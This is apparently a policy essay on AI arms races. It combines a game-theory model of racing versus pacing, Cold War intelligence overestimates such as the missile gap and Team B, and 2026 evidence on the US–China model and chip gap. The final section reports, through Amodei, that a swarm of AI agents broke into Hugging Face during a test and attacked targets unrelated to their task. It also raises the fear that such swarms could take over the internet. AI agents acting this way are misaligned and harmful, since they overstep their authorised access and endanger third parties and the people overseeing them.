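Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1 and which neither firm controls. There is no danger until the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means both firms advance at speed g.

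The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster during a race compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each gains from its own extra progress but loses from its rival's, and the net increase in each firm's profit growth equals the lower cutoff. When the rate of disaster is below that cutoff, both firms are better off racing, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing permanently. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

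The next table applies these formulas with α = 2 and β = 1, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, and a constant rate of disaster. Each percentage is the chance of a disaster during one unit of time beyond the safe level. In one unit, a racing firm multiplies its profits by about seven if its rival stands still.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
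|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | Below 53% | 53–78% | Above 78% |
| 0.50 | Below 39% | 39–63% | Above 63% |
| 0.90 | Below 10% | 10–18% | Above 18% |

A worst-case assumption about a rival's conduct matters most in the middle column. There, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, and so will its rival. In the left-hand column, firms race even if they trust each other. In the right-hand column, a rival's determination to race does not give a leader enough reason to race all the time.

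Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the safe level then give up less speed. When the rate of safety progress, g, rises from 0.25 to 0.90, the danger needed to sustain pacing falls from 53 per cent to 10 per cent. Safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier. But it may not end racing. If the danger starts at zero and grows steadily as capability outruns safety, permanent racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capability.

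These percentages are very high because the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. If capability starts far beyond the safe level, the firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so both keep racing.

Firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race permanently once it sees the other stop pacing. The threat is credible in the middle column because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. This combines the two views of arms races, because each firm reassures the other by pacing and deters it by being ready to race.

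The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model, which is when the rival finds out. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead afterwards. A longer delay makes this more tempting. The table gives the longest delay at which pacing can be sustained, calculated from their formulas with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3.

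| Chance of disaster in one unit of time | Longest delay, in units of time |
|---:|---:|
| 39% | 0 |
| 45% | 0.09 |
| 53% | 0.27 |
| 59% | 0.61 |
| 63% or more | Any |

If a unit of time is a year, firms facing a 53 per cent chance of disaster can keep pacing only if each learns of the other's internal progress within 0.27 years, or about three months. The firms in this example are extremely impatient, and halving their discount rate raises the limit to 0.63 years, or more than seven months. Whatever the figures, when the danger is between the two cutoffs there is a delay beyond which pacing collapses, and at lower levels of danger no amount of openness can sustain it.

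Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, could work inside each company and track that progress. Firms would then learn of each other's progress sooner, without having to trust each other's announcements.

The model probably understates the value of such access, because it assumes that an AI system does no harm until its developer deploys it. Developers already use their newest systems internally for research and engineering. If a hidden system could cause a disaster, a firm would want to know about its rival's internal work even if the rival had no chance of winning.

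## What past arms races show about overestimating and underestimating rivals

During the Cold War, American intelligence officers had to estimate Soviet strength without seeing it clearly, and they usually leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". The illustrative payoff table contradicts that belief, because racing against a weak rival scores 40 points less than going slowly. But the table's numbers are invented, and past arms races are a better guide to the harm overestimates do.

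Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the CIA's estimates of the Soviet Union, also says that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never asked whether American weapons, which Washington bought partly because of their estimates, would lead Moscow to build more.

Overestimation began early in the Cold War. Between 1946 and 1952, analysts usually predicted that the moment of greatest danger was eighteen months to two years away, and they kept postponing it. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 usable atomic bombs, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

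### Good information, wrong forecast: the naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British Admiralty warned the cabinet that Germany was secretly starting battleships ahead of its published schedule. The ships were dreadnoughts, a new type that made older battleships obsolete. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912 and had assumed Germany would have no more than 13. The Admiralty now thought Germany would have 17 and might have 21, but Germany had ten that spring.

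Critics at the time dismissed the warning as contractors' gossip, and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating to get a bigger budget. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the information was real and that naval leaders believed it. The naval attaché in Berlin, Herbert Heath, reported that Germany had placed contracts about six months early. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, went to Danzig to look at the Schichau shipyard. When the yard refused to let him in, he walked out onto the sea ice and saw workers laying a battleship's keel before the contract was due. Dawson also learned that Krupp, which made Germany's naval guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, roughly as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

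Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted in March that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had done it to get a better price, and that one yard had started work to avoid laying off its men.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Its director of intelligence thought Germany could build a battleship in as little as 30 months, or less with a secret head start. German yards took 36 to 40 months, because the navy kept changing its designs and the armour arrived late. British visitors had seen the modern factories but knew little about these delays. Neither of the two ships entered service early.

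The Admiralty asked for six new dreadnoughts, and its opponents in the cabinet offered four. Winston Churchill, one of those opponents, later joked that "we finally compromised on eight," according to the International Churchill Society. The expense helped bring on the tax-raising "people's budget" and the political fight that followed.

Seligmann calls the error "understandable" and thinks naval leaders were probably being prudent. Their longer-term worry also had some basis. In July 1912 Churchill, who by then ran the navy, told Parliament that Germany had 18 battleships launched within the past ten years, up from 11 a decade earlier, while Britain still had 25 (Hansard (1912)). The theory of "over insurance" holds up fairly well here, since the extra ships cost money but did not endanger the people who built them, whereas an AI program that cuts safety work to go faster could endanger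 its own developers.

A government could easily repeat this mistake. If it counts a rival's chips and data centres, as Dawson did with keels and nickel, it can be right about every purchase and still wrong about when the finished system will appear.

### Continuing after the threat had faded: the German bomb

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. American officials believed the German project was well ahead of their own, according to the historian Houghton. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. By the end of that year the Germans thought a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, though they continued small-scale research (Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*).

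In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Belfield and Ruhl call the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint, a rush to beat a rival that was not really racing. The project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944. They argue it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies a working design to steal. Even so, they say the scientists were "surely right" to push for it in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany.

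That defence weakens later in the war. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American mission to investigate the German program, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, did not slow. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December because Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, and officials forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues (IEER's *Always the Target*). According to CERN Courier, few others questioned whether to continue, although everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

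By then the project had other purposes. Leaders wanted to end the war with Japan, and some were thinking about the Soviet Union. Those may have been good reasons to continue, but they weren't why most of the scientists had joined. Nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop. If governments write triggers for starting an AI crash program, they therefore also need triggers for ending it, because people quickly find new reasons to continue a large project.

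In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the same scientists, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, a disaster for every country. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and later work supported him. Arthur Compton, who supervised the early research, wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Compton, at least, did not think that stopping even the worst possible rival justified every risk. Physicists could assess this risk on paper before the first test, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation for loss of control.

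### The missile gap

In 1955 American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes the error to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival wants what one's own side would want. The United States had built a large fleet of long-range bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped end the belief in a "bomber gap" by 1958.

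A more serious scare was already under way. Until March 1957, analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs (intercontinental ballistic missiles) in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested one in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Garthoff describes the reaction as somewhat panicked. The table compares the official forecasts he collected with the number of missiles the Soviet Union deployed.

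| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual number |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | about 200 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

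Before 1961, the evidence about Soviet ICBMs was so thin that US intelligence agencies could draw opposite conclusions from it. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took this to mean that the missile worked and deployment had begun. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, and they were right. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961.

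The Army and Navy had given much lower numbers all along, and the Air Force much higher ones. Garthoff points out that intelligence chiefs fought hard over estimates that affected their own services' programs, and the Air Force stood to gain most from a race in land-based missiles.

The United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. It went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In his 1967 speech calling for planning against a worst plausible case, McNamara also said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal with accurate information about Soviet plans. He defended the 1961 decision to build up as reasonable given the evidence available, but accepted that it must have influenced what the Soviet Union did next.

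Belfield and Ruhl think the rush to build missiles also led sooner to a world where a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Both countries were developing these missiles anyway, so the overestimate probably explains how many were built, and when, better than why they were built at all.

It was reasonable to fear a large Soviet force in late 1957. By 1960 the fear was harder to defend, because accepting the Air Force's figures meant disregarding two other services that had seen the same evidence. In December 1960 the Air Force warned that the Soviet Union might exploit its advantage within 24 months. The Cuban missile crisis came within that time, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union backed down.

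### When the forecasts ran too low

From 1963 the estimates were too low instead of too high, as the last four rows of the table show. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, and that several hundred would do. Garthoff finds this difficult to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had opted for more than 1,000.

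The strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew attention to the low forecasts in 1974. They were evidence against the belief that American planners always exaggerated the threat and so drove the arms race by themselves. *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) cites Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads about as much as it informs. But Gray thought the popular belief in a race had some justification, since each country followed the other's weapons programs almost desperately.

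The overestimates and underestimates may have had the same cause. Analysts who treat a rival's plans as fixed will miss how it responds to their own country's actions. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. That sequence fits the spiral view of arms races but does not prove it, because Soviet leaders wanted political equality with the United States and might have built as many missiles whatever Washington did.

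American analysts also overestimated one Soviet missile force while underestimating another. In 1960, while still expecting hundreds of ICBMs, they forecast that the Soviet Union would stop at 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe and Asia but not America. It built 709. Soviet planners were worried about the American and allied forces around their borders, regions that American analysts considered secondary. Similarly, a government that judges a rival's AI only by its most capable model could overestimate the rival at the frontier and underestimate its work with cheaper systems.

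The low forecasts did the United States little direct harm, because it already had a large force that could survive an attack. The main harm was the alarm that followed when officials discovered the mistake.

### Correcting one error with another

In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let a panel of outside critics write its own assessment of Soviet aims from the same secret evidence that the official analysts used. In its report, which the CIA has since released, the panel, known as Team B, admitted that its members had twelve weeks or less and that this was not enough.

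Team B thought the Soviet Union might expect, within ten years, to be strong enough to challenge the West directly and win. Garthoff finds that nearly all its criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that every error overstated the danger. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 of its new Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It described a relentless military build-up just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. Team B also had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to find submarines without using sound, but it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, so finding nothing could not reassure it.

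Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, which became too high anyway. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official forecasts of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. Many Americans came to fear a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most U.S. land-based missiles. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) concludes that this window never existed. He reports that some projections put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. In 1990, the Soviet Union had 10,700 long-range warheads in total, including those on submarines and bombers.

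In 1982, CIA analysts found one reason for the inflated totals. Their forecast for each weapon was plausible by itself, but the Soviet Union could not have bought all the weapons forecast without an enormous rise in spending. Worst-case assumptions about AI can go wrong in the same way. A rival may plausibly have found a better training method, smuggled in enough chips, hired the right people or won its government's full support, but it is much less likely to have done all four.

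Soviet intelligence also assumed the worst. In 1981 it began an unprecedented alert for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies, and the alarm peaked in late 1983.

Team B has defenders. Commenting on Garthoff's paper, the political scientist Stephen Rosen agreed that some of Team B's projections were wrong but thought the exercise had forced analysts to accept that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war differently from Americans. Another commentator, Richard Betts, regretted that it ended before the two sides had properly argued out their differences. Competing teams are a good idea in principle, but the government chose Team B's members because they already thought the estimates were too complacent, and it set up no panel to argue the reverse. Garthoff would have liked a more imaginative "Team C". Within ten years, a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was proposing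 radical disarmament.

Iraq is a more harmful example of overcorrection. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but missed most of a large secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered it after Iraq's defeat. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies, determined not to be fooled again, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. When evidence was missing, they often assumed Iraq was hiding it. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own investigators then found no stockpiles and no nuclear program since 1991. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Iraq's past deception made suspicion reasonable, but UN inspectors had returned in late 2002 and were finding no sign of a revived nuclear program, and a few more months of inspections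 would have done far less harm than the war.

### What restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have risked

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Houghton writes that most American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date. York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. It tested its bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test. Many officials had forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it, and they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

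The surprise set off a search for a dramatic response, so here an underestimate helped speed up an arms race. Teller and others called for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which they thought could be 1,000 or more times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, asked its nine scientific advisers whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Eight of them, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met in October 1949 and unanimously opposed an all-out effort, although they gave a determined program a better than even chance of success within five years. They also recommended making more atomic bombs, designing new types, and continuing research on "boosting", which uses a small amount of hydrogen fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

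Six of the advisers wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge. All eight considered that the Soviet Union might go ahead regardless, and argued that the United States could answer an attack with comparable force using its stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that it could probably detect a test. Supporters of the Super argued that a Soviet version was only a matter of time, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. President Truman sided with them in January 1950. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that he did so before the public could debate the question.

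Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked 25 years later what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. His answer is unusually useful because he compared the actual dates with two imaginary histories in which the Soviet Union ignores American restraint. The Soviet Union had in fact begun its own high-priority program at about the same time as the United States.

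| First test | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large US atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb using some hydrogen fuel | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| US superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

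The Soviet test of August 1953 is the turning point in both imaginary histories. The bomb was not a true superbomb, and its yield of a few hundred kilotons was about the same as or less than that of the largest American atomic bomb. But American scientists would have recognised at once that it used hydrogen fuel, and York thinks the government would have responded with a crash program. He expects the scientists would have needed no more time than they did in reality, and probably less, because they would have had three more years of theory, results from the boosting experiments and much better computers.

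In the worst plausible case, the United States would have tested its superbomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. York thinks a few months either way would have mattered little, because building a large number of weapons takes several years after a successful test, and the United States had more factories for making them. Meanwhile, it would still have had its atomic bombs.

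York thinks the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer without the American test of November 1952, which proved that a much more powerful design existed. He also suspects that the test's fallout gave Soviet scientists some clues. Soviet weapons designers later denied learning anything useful from it. If they were right, York's most probable alternative would be closer to his worst plausible one, which he had already judged to be safe.

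Restraint might also have helped by delaying the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York thought they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of an agreement at much less than even, but thought one would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

One objection is that York knew when the Soviet test took place and Truman did not. A cautious president might have worried about a Soviet superbomb in 1953. York replies that even then the American stockpile would have been enough to keep the country safe. His choice of November 1955 as the worst plausible date is also easier to defend than most such limits, because American restraint probably would not have made Soviet scientists work faster than they did.

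York comes close to calculating regret. He takes the case in which restraint would have done worst and asks how much worse it would have been than racing. Supporters of the Super had correctly argued that a Soviet bomb was possible, but by York's account they were wrong that falling behind would be disastrous.

The committee's advice also resembles the version of Hedge that keeps a crash program ready to start, which is much more than slowing down. The United States would have continued related research, watched for Soviet tests, and kept another weapon that could do much the same job. Restraint carried little risk in 1950 because all of these safeguards were available. A government considering restraint in AI would need to know whether it could detect a rival's breakthrough, how long the rival would need to exploit it, and whether its own existing systems would be an adequate defence in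 the meantime.

### A rival that does not believe in restraint

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were only hiding their work more carefully.

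The United States had destroyed its biological weapons, so Soviet officials were racing against a program that no longer existed. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Alibek's account may make the program look more defensive than it was, since the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades and its generals wanted them for their own sake. But the treaty provided for no inspections, so a suspicious Soviet official could not verify that the Americans were complying. Western governments, also unable to check, suspected Soviet cheating but did not learn the scale of the program until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

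Both sides in the argument over AI can use this case. Critics of one-sided restraint can point out that the rival did not copy it or even believe it was real. Supporters can reply that the United States was no worse off for giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that the rival's continued program killed some of its own citizens.

### From counting missiles to judging software

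Historians and campaigners tend to write about the most dramatic mistakes, such as the missile gap, rather than the years when estimates were accurate. Garthoff's review partly corrects for this because it covers the whole Cold War. It finds that American analysts generally overstated the Soviet threat, with the missile forecasts of 1963 to 1968 as the main exception. For 17 long-range weapon systems in the 1970s and 1980s, they overestimated the speed of initial deployment in ten cases and underestimated it in one. This is much better evidence of a bias than a handful of scares, although it concerns one country's view of one rival.

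The direction of a bias is easier to establish than the harm it caused. A larger American arsenal may have provoked the Soviet build-up, or it may have prevented a war that a smaller one would have invited. York could reconstruct an alternative history in some detail because it depended on a few tests with known dates, and even then he had to guess how two governments would have behaved. No nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war with each other, so we also can't tell from history how much harm a fatal underestimate or a fatal spiral would have done.

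Missiles were also easier to assess than AI will be. Garthoff judges that estimates of existing Soviet forces were generally accurate from the early 1960s, once satellites could photograph launch sites, and that most errors were in forecasts. Analysts cannot settle arguments about AI in the same way by photographing data centres. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has.

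Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years before photographs disproved it, and launch sites took so long to build that the United States could have caught up if the fear had been justified. A developer can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines in hours. A government might therefore have less time to correct an underestimate than it did in the 1960s, and might never get comparable evidence that it has overestimated a rival.

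## What is known about rival AI programs in 2026, and how it is used

Outsiders can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, and most estimates of how far China trails the United States start with those tests. The best Chinese models are usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are proprietary and available only through the companies that own them. Analysts usually express the gap as the time since a proprietary model first did as well as the best open-weight one.

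### The gap in released models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly, so a figure quoted just after a Chinese release looks much more alarming than one quoted just before the next.

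Other estimates are somewhat larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average from the research group Epoch AI and a figure of Mozilla's own that compares the length of the tasks models can complete. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated the gap separately for 18 benchmarks (standard tests). Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who head national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views in the summer of 2026 in the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

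| What the estimate compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Best open-weight and best proprietary model, on one overall index | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's average | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, average over 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
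| Chinese and American frontier models, Baker's best guess | Summer 2026 | About 6 months |
| Chinese and American frontier models, Anthropic's view | Summer 2026 | 6–9 months |

The first four rows compare open models with closed ones. This is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because some open models are American and any closed Chinese model is left out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's calculation. The last two rows compare the countries directly. Anthropic and OpenAI know how good their own unreleased models are, which may be why their estimates are larger. But both companies sell American models, and Anthropic campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, which are easiest to defend if the American lead is real but easily lost.

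Forecasts of when the gap will close deserve little trust. In June 2026 Dborin fitted a line to the gaps on Artificial Analysis's headline index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. For the same date, Raschka calculated a gap of 93 days on another of the firm's indexes. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average gap over all 18 benchmarks had barely moved. A similar extrapolation is possible from Mozilla's figures, in which the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

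The choice of test can produce such a trend by itself. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, a weaker model can match them on it and still be far behind on harder work. The gap also varies between skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

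### What a released model cannot show

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That applies to both sides:

true gap = gap between releases + time the leader holds models back − time the follower holds models back

Suppose American companies test a new model privately for three months and Chinese companies for one. If the Chinese release comes 93 days after the American one, the true gap is about five months. China could be secretly level only if its developers held their best models back about three months longer than American companies do. This is possible, but Baker describes open release as a way for Chinese firms to win market share, which gives them a reason to release quickly. Comparing release dates would also miss a government project that never released anything. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder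 to sustain, so it also matters when neither side is far ahead.

China could erase the American lead without doing any research if its spies copied the weights of a leading American model. It would have the model overnight, and benchmarks would not show the change until somebody released or used the copy. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it this way. Parrack adds that the leading laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state and would probably need help.

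Chinese developers already use a slower method called distillation, in which they ask an American model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be about 18 months without it. Baker agrees that distillation helps, but believes Chinese researchers would have very capable models anyway. Chhabra says a distilled model stays a little behind the model it learns from, and its developers still need chips to run it.

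Outsiders may soon have less evidence of what Chinese AI models can do. Colin Kahl, who hosted the podcast, asked whether Beijing would restrict open-weight releases once the models could be used to attack China's own infrastructure, and Chhabra expected Chinese leaders to become concerned at some point. If the releases stopped, American analysts could take that as a sign of caution or, in the manner of Team B, of a secret breakthrough.

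### Counting chips

Computing power, or compute, is harder to hide than software and much harder to steal. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one and growing. Even if Parrack's estimate missed half of China's chips, the ratio would be 4.5 to one. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made a similar point in a 2024 interview, saying that its problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

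These totals are also incomplete. Kahl said that Chinese developers had trained some models on smuggled Nvidia chips, and mentioned reports that they rented computers in countries such as Malaysia. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He said it was "probably many years behind". If China learned to make good chips in large numbers, it would have little trouble powering them. Chhabra estimates that it is adding seven to eight times as much energy as the United States.

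*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a more basic objection to counting chips by country. It argues that the important figure is how much compute China can gather in one laboratory. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and perhaps to keep up as they grew to 500,000. It expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and a shortage would then be much harder to overcome by concentrating chips in one place.

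Evidence about chips, like the evidence about keels and nickel in 1909, can help rule out some claims about a rival's progress, but it doesn't show when the rival will finish. With the illustrative payoffs, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours racing only if the evidence cannot exclude a 71 per cent chance that the rival is already ahead. That is hard to argue about China, which seems to be months behind on models and has about a ninth of the compute. It is much easier to argue that China could draw level within a year or two, but against an equal rival the table favours Hedge.

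### What China's leaders and laboratories say they want

These figures don't show what China is trying to build. Rendall and colleagues saw no Chinese race towards superintelligence, but some Chinese companies talk as if they are in one. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said at the company's annual technology conference in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Liang has described DeepSeek's aim as AGI. However, these companies' ambitions don't amount to a national program, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

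Chinese officials mostly stress the dangers of AI, as Chen Yixin and the journal Qiushi did in autumn 2026. On 19 November Xi Jinping told President Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His statement is consistent both with fear of AI and with wanting the Americans to slow down while China catches up.

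Chhabra, who is more suspicious, expects Beijing to treat AI as it has treated other strategic industries, using heavy subsidies to win market share and then attacking competitors. He also notes that the Politburo has held a session on AI. This is stronger evidence that China wants to dominate a market than that it is racing towards superintelligence, which would require using scarce chips for research instead of serving customers.

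A change of vocabulary has made official statements harder to interpret. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". They discussed it in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A government that says it will lead in "super intelligence" may therefore mean systems far beyond human ability or just better chatbots. Analysts who treat such phrases as proof of intent could easily become alarmed without good reason.

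### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because models are now capable enough for researchers to study what goes wrong, which they weren't when others proposed a pause in 2023.

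Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

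Amodei does not want to give up the American lead. In January he described China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a second essay, in November, he wrote that stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety and keep U.S. limits on chip exports. His position treats the rival as behind, tries to keep it there, and uses some of the lead for safety, so it is not a worst-case assumption. It is closest to Hedge in the payoff table.

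A rough calculation shows why Amodei includes China in the plan. If American models could do the damage he fears 6 to 12 months after September 2026, and Chinese models follow six to nine months later, Chinese models could do it 12 to 21 months after that date. Baker said that companies which distil a model often copy its abilities without its safeguards. American pacing might postpone the danger from Chinese models but would not remove it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to distil. This effect could be large if Anthropic is right that distillation removes half or more of what would otherwise be an 18-month gap.

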